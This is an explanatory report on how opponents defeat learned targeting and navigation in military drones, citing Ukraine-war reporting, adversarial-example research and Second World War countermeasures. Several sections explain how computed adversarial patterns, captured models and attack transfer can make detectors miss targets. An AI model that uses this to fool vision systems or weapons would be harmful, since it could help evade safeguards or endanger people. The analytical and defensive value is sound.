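# How countermeasures defeat learned targeting and navigation in military autonomous systems

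## Learned targeting and navigation, and what a shared weakness is

A military autonomous system is a machine, most often a drone, that carries out part of its mission without a person steering it. Some of its software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. The rest is learned from data, usually many thousands of pictures, so nobody wrote the rule it uses to tell a tank from a barn. A manufacturer can install the same learned system in every drone it builds, and every copy then has the same blind spots. Opponents look for those blind spots. A countermeasure is anything they do to make a weapon or sensor fail, whether with paint, decoys, jamming or manoeuvre.

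Much of the public evidence about these systems in combat comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where heavy jamming has pushed both armies towards drones that can finish an attack on their own.

### One strike, from launch to impact

The strike described here is a composite, and few fielded drones perform every part of it. Small front-line quadcopters mostly skip the long-distance navigation because a pilot flies them almost to the target.

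Before launch, planners load a route into the drone. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, reports that routes for Ukraine's long-range drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, to steer around Russian air defences. The drone follows its route using conventional software. A satellite receiver works out the drone's position from the timing of radio signals, and the autopilot compares that position with the next waypoint and corrects the course.

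Satellite signals are faint by the time they reach a drone. Jamming drowns them out, and spoofing replaces them with false ones that make the drone miscalculate its position. Ukrainian drones bound for targets inside Russia must cross a strip of jamming and spoofing equipment about 60 km wide along the border. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, jamming has never completely suppressed satellite navigation, because designers add devices that resist it, but a drone that depends on satellites alone is unreliable.

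So the drone falls back on visual navigation, which may or may not use machine learning. It can compare what its camera sees with stored maps or photographs, which weapons did before they used machine learning. According to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, Tomahawk cruise missiles carried a scene-matching system in series production in the 1980s that correlated pictures by a fixed method. Newer versions are often learned. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones for Ukraine, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that his product matches terrain features to stored imagery with a deep neural network. A drone can also compare each camera frame with the one before and add up its own movements. The American maker Skydio could at first do this only below 30 metres, because the ground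 showed too few features from higher up, but later reached 300 metres with better geometry and more data.

Near the target, the autonomous system uses a detector, a learned system that finds and labels objects in an image, with a confidence score for each. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, has a detector trained on open-source data to pick out infantry, cars, trucks, artillery, air defences and tanks. CSIS gives its lock-on range as 1 km.

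On most drones a person then authorises the attack. A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot flew the drone by hand, picked out a moving car, waited for the red flash that confirmed a lock, and then let go of the stick.

Terminal guidance then steers the drone automatically over the last part of the flight, which on this drone is the last 500 metres. The maker, The Fourth Law, has also shown CSIS that one algorithm follows the target's movement across the picture, another manages the flight mechanics, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The neural network is learned, while the other two parts may be conventional, and other makers combine learned and conventional parts differently. Terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones ranges from a pre-programmed routine to a system that uses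 AI, according to Business Insider reporting relayed in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

Pilots hand over to onboard guidance because of local jamming. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that has locked on from farther out no longer needs its pilot's control within that range. CSIS reports that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those figures come from people who build and fly the drones, and nobody has published a controlled trial to support them.

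### How a detector learns, and what its threshold does

Training starts with people drawing boxes around objects in pictures and labeling each one, for example as "tank" or "truck". The network is a long series of calculations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each picture, the training program compares the network's boxes and labels with the human ones, calculates a single number for the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many passes through the pictures, errors become rare. It is hard to tell what the network has learned to recognize, which might be the shape of a turret or the churned mud that surrounds most tanks in the training footage.

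Labelling images takes a lot of work. In Ukraine, a Ministry of Defence team named Avengers wrote common rules for it, on matters such as image resolution and season, and recruited volunteers and private companies to do the labelling. The team also keeps a separate set of test images that never appear in training. These include tanks in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath anti-drone nets. This is sound practice, but it tests the system only against disguises that someone thought to include.

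A trained detector does not answer yes or no. For every candidate object it produces a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the designer picks a threshold *τ*. The software reports a detection only when

*s* ≥ *τ*.

In an invented example with a detection threshold of 0.6, a tank in the open scores 0.9 and counts as a detection, a half-hidden tank barely counts at 0.62, and a heap of scrap at 0.5 does not. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would make the scrap heap a target, while raising it to 0.7 would make the drone overlook the half-hidden tank. In general, no threshold removes both kinds of error. The score measures resemblance to the training examples and is not a tested probability that a tank is there. With the threshold at 0.6, a countermeasure can prevent detection of the half-hidden tank by lowering its score from 0.62 to 0.58, without making the tank invisible.

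Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press such scores on his screen. They were as high as 90% for some Russian vehicles in the foreground and lower for those farther away. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told the same outlet that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target covers only a few pixels, which explains part of the drop.

This may be why accounts of range disagree so much. CSIS gives an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer as saying in May 2025 that the cameras on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video feed, could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Better cameras and newer software would narrow that gap, but they had not closed it by 2026, when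 an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

### Three ways to defeat it

An opponent can deny a sensor its signal, for example by jamming satellite navigation or putting smoke in front of a camera. This works on both learned and conventional systems, since neither can use information it doesn't receive, and the opponent doesn't need to know how the system was trained.

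Another way is to leave the signal intact but show the system an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the examples in its training data. Snow can produce such an input by accident when a navigation system has learned the terrain only in summer, and people can also produce one on purpose. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, the Russians put tyres and different coats of paint on their planes so they would no longer match the stored pictures. Her account establishes what the crews were trying to do, but not whether it turned any drone away. Stripes on a truck are also out-of-distribution inputs, as long as nobody computed them against a particular detector.

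An adversarial pattern is computed to make a detector miss an object. For example, a program might choose the colours of a printed panel on a truck's roof to push one detector's score for "truck" below its threshold. A person looking down would still see a truck, with an odd picture on top. The pattern exploits the particular parameters that training produced, so it may not affect a detector with different ones. Ordinary disguise isn't fitted to particular parameters, so it is cruder but less tied to a single piece of software.

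### What the copies share, and what an opponent can find out

A shared weakness is a flaw present in every copy of the same software, so an adversary who discovers it can use it against all of them. A decoy that fools one human pilot may not fool another who is better rested or has seen the trick before, but drones with the same detector differ only in what their cameras see. When many drones fail at once because of a shared weakness, engineers call it a common-mode failure. The copies need not fail every time, because distance, light and angle all affect the detector's score. Estimating how much a shared flaw harms a whole force requires probability theory.

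In Ukraine, The Fourth Law sells its guidance module to dozens of drone manufacturers for roughly $50 to $100 apiece, so drones that look different can share the same flaw. But Ukrainian developers prefer many small models for particular jobs to a single large one, so a weakness in one model may not affect the others.

How an opponent finds the flaw depends on their access to the system. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the system's internals, including the trained parameters, and can calculate how any change to an image would change the score. An attacker with black-box access knows only how the system responds. That response may include the score when the system is tested on a workbench, but over a battlefield the attacker sees only whether the drone dived and what it dived at.

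Captured drones can in principle give either kind of access. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia computer module in the wreckage of a Russian drone, with the object-recognition code still readable. If the files included the trained parameters, they would give white-box access. Code without the parameters would reveal the design, and perhaps the list of things the drone looks for, but not the values from which to calculate an adversarial pattern.

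CSIS found that adversaries can replicate drone hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software delays them for much longer. Russian specialists have examined a damaged Bumblebee, a semi-autonomous Ukrainian quadcopter. In two technical reports, summarised in VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, they remarked on the quality of its circuit boards and chips, listed the limits of a prototype, and predicted wider use.

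Findings from wreckage also go out of date. In The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, researchers who dismantle Russian weapons at an institution under Ukraine's Defence Ministry say that reconstructing a technology can take months or even years. They say an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, and that Russia can introduce further modifications after two or three. Those estimates are for whole drones, including their engines, radios and navigation, and a maker might replace a detector's parameters faster.

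Watching attacks fail takes fewer resources but is much less informative. Combat footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Viewers learned that the drone could lose its lock, but not whether the cause was the shape of the debris, the light or a fault in the steering. Finding out would take many more attacks under varied conditions.

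CSIS describes Ukrainian engineers building on open-source vision software and existing models to save time and money. An opponent can download the same software and models and study them with white-box access, without capturing a system. The attack they develop may not work on the fielded version. An attack transfers if it works against a system other than the one it was designed on, or if it was designed on a computer and works in the physical world.

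### How much autonomy was in use by late 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army had used AI drones at scale. By spring 2026 the National Guard programmer who spoke to Euromaidan Press was describing "task-level autonomy", in which automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual lock-on each worked separately, but nobody could yet combine them into a reliable system. Drones with such functions still made up a small percentage of the millions that both sides had deployed, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), an analysis from September by Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame.

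The sources contradict one another about human control, sometimes over a single event. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, describes the drone as having no connection to its operator and determining its targets on its own. McAuliffe classes the strike as a lesser form of autonomy because people had chosen the petrol station and the software chose only the final aim point. In International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, investigators say that operators sent the drone to the general area, where it picked out its target, most likely some propane tanks. The writers largely agree on the physical facts but disagree over whether choosing a place counts as choosing a target.

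Other differences between reports are harder to reconcile. Meduza wrote in July 2026 that every drone still needs at least one human operator. The same month, Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* relayed a Ukrainian defence adviser's description of a recovered Molniya, a Russian attack drone, with a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna or video link. It flies to preset waypoints, and its network then searches for a target and attacks it. By late October, the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov was reporting dozens of such drones a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*.

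A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could have approved or stopped the attack after launch. It is weaker evidence of how much the software decided, because sending a drone to a spot with one obvious object leaves the software little to decide. With no person to check the detector's proposed target before the dive, a countermeasure only has to fool the detector.

Nearly all the claims about Russian drones come from Ukrainian officials and investigators. Ukrainians mostly describe their own systems as having a human in charge. Ministry of Defence rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, and The Fourth Law's staff told NPR in October that humans select the targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in the account UNIAN carried that all systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. Mykhailo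 Fedorov, then recently defence minister, described an exception in July. He said that Ukraine had struck targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses them itself and has no radio connection to a pilot, and that Ukraine had not put it into mass production.

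## Theory: why one flaw can defeat many machines, and for how long

When a drone chooses its own target and has no radio link, nobody can correct it in flight, and the same is true of every other drone running the same software. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, analyzed this danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), when such weapons barely existed. He argued from three premises: identical software fails in the same way, an opponent looks for the failure, and the damage can spread before people intervene.

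### Scharre's premises

A flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every other weapon of that type, so Scharre tells planners to add up the harm that all of them could do if they failed together. Copies of a learned system share their flaws almost by definition, although they may not all fail identically, because their cameras see different things. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group EFF, Eckersley (2018) applies the same reasoning to hacking, arguing that someone who can seize one drone may be able to seize every drone that shares its code.

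Scharre points out that weapons, unlike nuclear reactors, face an opponent who has every reason to look for ways to make them fail. One method he lists is "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a system's predictable behaviour without breaking into its computer. Putting tyres on a bomber's wings would count. Zachary Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that defenders have more control than attackers over the surroundings in which the weapon must work, so they may be better placed to do this. The opponent may still fail to find a flaw. Eckersley says that black-box access is enough to fool a learned classifier fairly efficiently, but an opponent who can only watch drones crash has a poor form of that access.

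How far the damage spreads depends on how much a weapon can do before someone stops it. Scharre compares weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it finds. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target. A hypothetical drone with several missiles and no supervisor could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

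Scharre also cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries engaged targets 11 times and brought down friendly aircraft in two of those engagements. Human supervision did not prevent either error, but the crews could stop firing afterwards. He thinks a Patriot with nobody to halt it could have shot down many more, since coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in an area with 60 batteries.

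Scharre worries mostly about weapons that hit the wrong things, whereas most countermeasures work if the weapon misses. A drone that dives into a pile of debris is lost and leaves the target standing. Commanders can limit the losses by stopping launches, but first they have to notice the problem, and a rise in misses is much harder to notice than the loss of a friendly aircraft.

Suppose a drone normally misses a quarter of the time, roughly what CSIS reports for terminal guidance, and a new paint scheme raises this to 60%. A crew that launches ten drones would then expect six misses. Without the paint, six or more misses would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so the crew might well be suspicious. But if a hundred crews each launched ten drones, about two would see such a run even with no countermeasure in use, so someone has to pool the crews' results to detect the pattern.

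### Soldiers share habits too

Scharre argues that people should stay involved because they differ from one another, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

But armies work hard to remove this variety among soldiers. Soldiers learn from the same manuals and practise the same reactions, and an opponent who has read the manual can set a trap for everyone who follows it. Scharre's Patriot case provides some evidence for this. He blames the shootdowns partly on unwarranted trust in the automation, and recommends changing the training and culture that crews share.

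This shows that human errors are correlated, but not that they are as correlated as the errors of copies of the same software. People can also change faster. An officer can tell every pilot in the morning that the tanks beside the road are wooden, and most of them will look more carefully that afternoon. The maker of a detector has to retrain it, test it and install the new version.

A different reply is that the weapon is only one step in a longer process. Partly for this reason, *AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, judges the real risk from common fears about autonomy to be low. CNA is discussing civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces, but the argument also applies to misses, because a surveillance drone that films each strike would reveal a countermeasure sooner. The argument is weakest for drones that fly beyond anyone's view.

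### The arithmetic of common-mode failure

Probability theory can put numbers on the difference between a force whose failures are independent and one whose failures come together. Suppose that *n* drones each fail with probability *p*, and that the correlation between the failures of any two drones is *r*. At *r* = 0, one drone's failure gives no information about the next, and at *r* = 1 either all of them fail or none does. The expected number of failures is *np* whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is

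*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The part outside the square brackets is what the variance would be if the drones failed independently. The second term inside the brackets arises because each drone can be paired with *n* − 1 others, and each pair adds variance in proportion to *r*.

If each of 100 drones has a 0.1 probability of failing, the expected number of failures is ten at every value of *r*. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and roughly how far the number of failures usually is from the average) is 3 at *r* = 0, about 10 at *r* = 0.1 and 30 at *r* = 1.

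A weak correlation between drone failures can do most of the harm of a perfect one. For example, a correlation of 0.1 can arise when about seven of 100 drones fail on nine days out of ten, and about 38 fail on the tenth, when the opponent has a countermeasure in place. If failures were independent, a commander who needs 80 working drones would have them more than 999 times in 1,000. With the bad tenth day, the commander has them only about nine times in ten, which is no better than at *r* = 1.

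Correlation can sometimes help. If the plan needed 95 working drones, it would succeed only about 6% of the time if the drones failed independently, but 90% of the time if they all worked or all failed together. Common-mode failure does the most harm to a force that has built in a margin for ordinary losses, because it can exceed that margin.

People can also measure the correlation *r*, at least in the laboratory. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposes a test for whether two observers, human or machine, make their errors on the same images. The test counts how often both are right or both are wrong, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which gives a statistic called Cohen's kappa. When the two observers have the same error rate, kappa equals *r*.

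If a detector makes any errors, two copies of it would have a kappa of 1 on identical frames, because they would make the same errors. Two pilots would score lower, but probably above zero, because everyone finds a half-hidden tank hard to spot. Such a test could show how much of the human variety Scharre describes remains after military training.

The formula assumes that bad days happen by chance, but an opponent who has found a flaw can wait to exploit it until the day of an important attack. The average of ten failures then understates the harm, because the failures fall on the missions that matter most.

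### What varied software would buy

The natural remedy is to stop using one detector everywhere. Suppose an army divides its 100 drones equally among *k* different detectors. To keep the sums simple, assume that drones with the same detector always fail together, and write *c* for the correlation between the failures of different detectors. The standard deviation becomes

30 × √([1 + (*k* − 1)*c*] / *k*).

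If an attack on one detector never transfers to another, *c* is 0. If every attack transfers, *c* is 1, and using different detectors adds no protection.

| Number of different detectors | Standard deviation, *c* = 0 | Standard deviation, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 21 | 26 |
| 4 | 15 | 24 |
| 10 | 9 | 22 |

If attacks do not transfer between detectors, using four detectors instead of one halves the standard deviation of the number of failures and cuts the chance of losing all 100 drones at once from 10% to 0.01%. The expected number of failures is still ten, however, and the chance of losing at least 25 drones together rises from 10% to 34%, because any of the four detectors can fail. The army also has four sets of software to test and repair.

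With *c* at 0.5, most of that benefit disappears. The standard deviation never falls below about 21, however many detectors the army buys. Only experiments can measure *c* for real detectors, but there are theoretical reasons, based on where the flaws come from, to expect that it is not zero.

### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the oldest widely accepted explanation. It starts with a very simple learned system, a linear model, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight set during training and adds up the results to get a score.

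Now let an attacker change every pixel by a tiny amount, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Each change lowers the score a little, and none of them cancels another. If there are *n* weights with an average size of *m* (ignoring plus and minus signs), and the attacker changes each pixel by *ε*, the score moves by

*ε* × *m* × *n*.

A model with one weight per pixel has 10,000 weights for a 100-by-100-pixel grey picture. If the average weight is 0.01 and each pixel changes by 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the score moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. Each pixel changes by less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

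Detectors commonly use a standard S-shaped curve to convert a raw sum like this one into a confidence between 0 and 1. On that curve, a shift of 1 in the sum lowers the half-hidden tank's confidence from 0.62 to about 0.38, well below the threshold of 0.6. The tank in the open would fall only from 0.9 to 0.77 and would still be detected.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If dirt or camera noise brightened some pixels and darkened others without regard to the weights, the effects would mostly cancel, and the typical shift in this example would be about 0.01, a hundredth as large. A detector can therefore cope with a dusty lens and still fail against a pattern that someone computed for it.

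Goodfellow and his colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misread 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of the altered ones, which people could still read. They argued that deep networks, which have many layers of calculation, fail for the same reason, because their designers keep them nearly linear to make training easier. They also found that the direction of the change matters more than its exact form, so an attacker can choose from a broad range of patterns.

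Researchers dispute whether this linear account explains deep networks. Many deep networks consist of flat pieces joined at creases, like a folded sheet of paper. If the linear account were literally right, a picture and its altered version should lie on the same flat piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lay on different pieces, with more creases along the attacker's direction than along a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear models do not always have the weakness, which also counts against the account, but its controlled experiments gave the account some further support. Small pushes can still add up across creases if the slope keeps roughly the same direction. The pushes add up exactly in a linear model, and their accumulation probably explains part of the weakness in deep networks.

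### Cues that work until someone alters them

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks at the training data instead. Training rewards a network for using any cue that predicts the right label, even one a person would not notice. Some cues, such as a tank's overall shape, are hard to alter, while others are faint textures that a small change can reverse.

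Let *y* be +1 for one kind of object and −1 for the other, and let *f*(*x*) be the strength of some cue in picture *x*. The cue is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over the data is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an opponent has made the most damaging permitted change to every picture. A cue that is useful but not robust helps the network classify objects in training, but gives an opponent a way to mislead it in war.

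Their most striking experiment shows that such cues carry real information. They slightly altered pictures of, say, dogs until an ordinary network labelled them as cats. They then filed these pictures under "cat", did the same for the other categories, and trained a new network on nothing else. To a person, practically every label was wrong, yet the new network could still classify unaltered pictures. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the test on a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the new network got 62% right, against the 10% that guessing would give. The faint changes must have contained information that also distinguishes cats from dogs in ordinary pictures.

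This also explains why an attack on one detector can transfer to another. Detectors that two teams train separately on similar pictures will probably rely on similar cues, because the pictures contain the same cues. An opponent who reverses one of those cues has a good chance of fooling both detectors.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that not every flaw is of this kind. Crawford and colleagues separate attacks that exploit cues in the data from those that exploit a quirk of one particular trained network. To tell them apart, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting points, then checked whether altered pictures that fooled the original network also changed the output of the other four. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to three steps out of 255, about 40% of the successful attacks hardly affected the retrained networks. At eight steps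 only 0.2% did, which means the stronger attacks almost always used cues that the retrained networks had also learned.

Another of their results matters more for anything that has to work outdoors. They altered pictures to exploit quirks of one network, then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured them. About 86% went back to their correct label, whereas ordinary attack pictures kept their false label about 95% of the time. The test used tiny photographs on a computer, not vehicles seen from a drone, but a painted panel must also survive changes of angle and light. If detectors behave in the same way, retraining from a new starting point would not remove most of the flaws an opponent can use in the field.

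So networks need to differ in more than their random choices. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the answers of twelve networks that differed only in those choices. Attack pictures designed against a single member still made the whole group wrong 87.9% of the time. When a deep network and a simple linear-type network both misread an attack picture, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. In such cases, the deep network agreed less often, 54.3% of the time, with a network of very different design that responds only near familiar examples.

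That last type of network still misread 55.4% of the attack pictures, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, so a confidence threshold would have stopped it from acting on its mistakes. Scharre would want this from a weapon that might otherwise hit a friendly vehicle. It would not help against an opponent who is hiding a tank, because the weapon would not attack the tank if a strange pattern lowered its detector's confidence.

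### How long a flaw stays open

In the worst case, the opponent has a countermeasure that works on every copy. The engineers then have to repair the software, and once they do, the opponent has to find another flaw. The following timing model is this report's own, and it is deliberately simple and uses invented numbers.

Let *D* be the adaptation time, the number of days from the first successful use of the countermeasure to the release of a working repair. It includes the time that people need to notice the misses, collect pictures, retrain the detector and test it. Let *A* be the number of days from the release of the repair to the appearance of the next countermeasure. One full cycle lasts *A* + *D* days, and the drones are exposed for *D* of them, so the share of time exposed is

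*D* / (*A* + *D*).

With *D* = 10 and *A* = 30, the share is 10/40, or 25%. It depends only on the ratio of the two times, so either repairing twice as fast or making the opponent take twice as long lowers it to 14%.

This assumes that every drone gets the repair on the day of its release. Suppose instead that crews install it at an even pace over the following 20 days. The first drone is exposed for 10 days out of 40 and the last for 30, so the average is 20 days, or 50%. Slow installation has doubled the average exposure, even though the engineers and the opponent work as fast as before.

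It also changes which improvement is worth making. With the 20-day installation, halving the repair time from 10 days to 5 lowers the average exposure from 50% to 43%, while halving the installation time to 10 days lowers it to 37.5%. Both changes shorten the average drone's exposure by five days, but an earlier repair also means the opponent starts on the next countermeasure five days earlier. If installation took longer than 30 days, the last drones would receive the repair for one countermeasure after the next had already appeared.

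The model's weakest assumption is that the opponent starts searching for a new countermeasure only when the old one stops working. An opponent could instead prepare several and hold them back. *A* would then fall to almost nothing, and the drones would be exposed nearly all the time until the supply ran out. The theory of easily altered cues suggests that the supply could be large. If pictures of the latest paint scheme are added to the training data, the detector learns about that paint but can still rely on other easily altered cues.

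Adversarial training, which retrains a network on attacks that defeat it, goes further. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it meant an attacker needed a change roughly four times as large to manipulate those cues. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%, and large enough changes still worked. This kind of repair lengthens *A* by making the opponent's job harder.

Routine changes could also help, even when nobody knows about a flaw. According to estimates researchers gave The Kyiv Independent, Russia can modify a drone before Ukraine finishes developing a countermeasure to the previous version. A modification helps only if it affects the flaw, so replacing the radio would not fix a flaw in the detector.

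One advantage of slow installation is that it temporarily gives the army variety it would otherwise have to buy. Halfway through the 20 days, half of the drones have the old software and half have the new. The old countermeasure works only on those with the old software, and if the repair contains a fault of its own, only the updated ones have it.

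## The historical record: homing weapons and radar before machine learning

The numbers in the timing model are invented because armies rarely publish how long a repair took. Governments have opened enough files on the Second World War and parts of the Cold War to supply some real dates. None of the weapons and radars in these files learned from data. Engineers built the same fixed sensing rule into every copy of a design, and an opponent who worked out the rule could satisfy it with something other than the real target.

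### A torpedo that steered towards noise

In September 1943 German U-boats began firing torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of a US Navy report written soon after the war, explains how they worked. The U-boat aimed the torpedo, like any other, at the point where the ship would be. Underwater microphones in the torpedo's nose fed two electrical channels, one more sensitive to sound from the left and the other to sound from the right. When one channel became louder than the other by a set margin, the rudder swung hard to that side and stayed there until the other channel was louder by the same margin, so the torpedo weaved towards the propellers.

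By early 1943, before they had encountered the weapon, the Allies had intelligence that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo, and they made countermeasures a high priority. They could also learn from similar weapons of their own. According to WW2DB, the American research office that developed a homing torpedo also developed a countermeasure to it.

The obvious countermeasure was to make a noise louder than the ship. Both navies already towed pairs of steel bars that clattered together in the water to set off acoustic mines, and they adapted these to draw torpedoes away from ships. An American version was in production by July 1943.

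The first attack came on 20–22 September, against two Atlantic convoys. Acoustic torpedoes sank at least two escorts and damaged another. On 23 September the British Admiralty issued an assessment that included tactical advice. One option was to slow down, because the torpedo could detect a ship at 7 knots from only about a fifth as far away as the same ship at 15 knots. But a slow ship was an easier target for ordinary torpedoes. The other option was to outrun the acoustic torpedo. The Allies first estimated that this required 20 knots, then 25, then 20 again as their intelligence changed.

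By the end of 1943 escorts could tow one or two noisemakers about 200 yards behind them. Advice on tactics had come within three days of the first attack and the equipment after about three months, but both followed more than half a year of preparation. The noisemakers restricted the ship's movements, interfered with its sonar and gave the submarine early warning of the ship's approach.

The number of noisemakers a ship needed depended on how well the torpedo's microphones picked up sound from behind, which the Allies did not know. A torpedo approaching from behind the ship might pass over the noisemaker and detect the ship ahead. If its microphones still picked up enough sound from the rear, the louder noisemaker would turn it back. Otherwise it would continue and hit the ship. The British planned for the worse case and designed a set of two noisemakers side by side. The Americans thought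 one would probably be enough, and a single noisemaker was much easier to make and handle.

In June 1944 the US Navy captured the submarine U-505 with two of the torpedoes aboard. Measurements showed that their microphones were far less sensitive to the rear than the Americans had assumed, so using a single noisemaker now looked risky. Yet in sea trials that October, one noisemaker generally protected the ship. The torpedoes weaved so widely behind the noisemaker that they never passed directly over it.

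Engineers could explain this only after the war. With ordinary ship noise, the rudder moved when the two channels differed by 2 or 3 decibels. The loud clatter of the bars raised that margin to more than 12 decibels, but the channels never differed by more than about 12, so the torpedo held its turn until the noisemaker was well off to one side and the sound weaker. Although people had designed every part of the torpedo and the Allies had two of them to examine, the countermeasure worked partly for a reason the Allies had not foreseen.

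The combat record is harder to interpret than the trials. The Allies counted 51 probable torpedo hits by the end of the war in Europe. Seven were on ships towing noisemakers, four on ships moving at under 9 knots, and 40 on ships that probably used no countermeasure. The small number of hits on ships towing noisemakers suggests that the devices helped, but nobody can calculate a success rate because the Allies had no record of most of the torpedoes that missed.

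The Germans misjudged their results by more. A German war order claimed 12 escorts sunk in the September battle, but the Allies had lost three. A command that overestimates its successes fourfold will probably be slow to notice a countermeasure.

German commanders eventually reacted, reportedly telling U-boat crews not to fire near a noisemaker unless they were almost directly behind the target. They also had a new torpedo, the T11, which the naval weapons reference site NavWeaps describes as an improved version less influenced by the British noisemaker. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* attributes no hits to the T11, so while this case gives a date for the countermeasure, it doesn't establish when the Germans had a working fix, if they ever did.

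### Foil strips, and why both sides held them back

A radar sends out radio waves and displays the echoes. Strips of foil cut to the right length for the radar's wavelength return a very strong echo for their size, and a bundle weighing a few pounds can look like a bomber on the screen. The British called the strips Window, the Germans called them Düppel, and they are now called chaff.

Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate* (1950), recounts that his scientific adviser, Lindemann, suggested the idea in 1937 and that secret trials succeeded in early 1942. Bomber crews wanted to use it at once, but Fighter Command wanted to keep it secret until Britain had a countermeasure, because German bombers could drop the same strips and blind the radars that defended British cities.

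German specialists had the same worry. They met about the threat in January 1942, according to *Düppel considerations*, a museum page that summarises a dated list from a wartime German document. O'Dell, an RAF squadron leader, writes in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that German experiments that year so horrified Göring, the head of the German air force, that he banned further work, even on a remedy. The ban must have been partial or temporary, because the list records the air ministry calling for immediate work on a remedy in October 1942 and a test station reporting on one possible method in January 1943.

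Both sides knew of the same countermeasure for about 18 months without using it. Britain reconsidered because the German bomber force had declined, so German copies would do less harm, and because British engineers had modified their radars to limit the effect. *Chaff (countermeasure)* adds that Fighter Command had new radars on much shorter wavelengths, which it expected to cope with German foil. At a meeting on 22 June 1943, Churchill and his commanders agreed to use Window as soon as German copies could no longer disrupt the invasion of Sicily. IEEE AESS's *History Column Chaff* dates Churchill's final authorisation to 23 July.

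Churchill's experts expected Window to cut bomber losses by more than a third, so waiting meant losing bombers that it could have saved. These were probably fewer than a third of all the bombers lost in those 18 months, because using Window earlier would also have made the Germans respond earlier. Churchill thought the timing was about right, though he conceded that there was no clear answer. The Germans did copy Window in the winter and spring of 1943–44, but by then they had few bombers left to benefit from it.

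Using a countermeasure reveals it, so the enemy may copy it or repair the weakness it exploits. The British mostly feared copying, since radars on both sides showed echoes in the same way. An adversarial pattern computed against one army's detector would be of little use to that army unless its opponent ran similar software, so copying is a bigger danger where both armies build on the same open-source models. The enemy may repair the weakness in either case, which gives the side using the countermeasure a reason to save it for an important attack.

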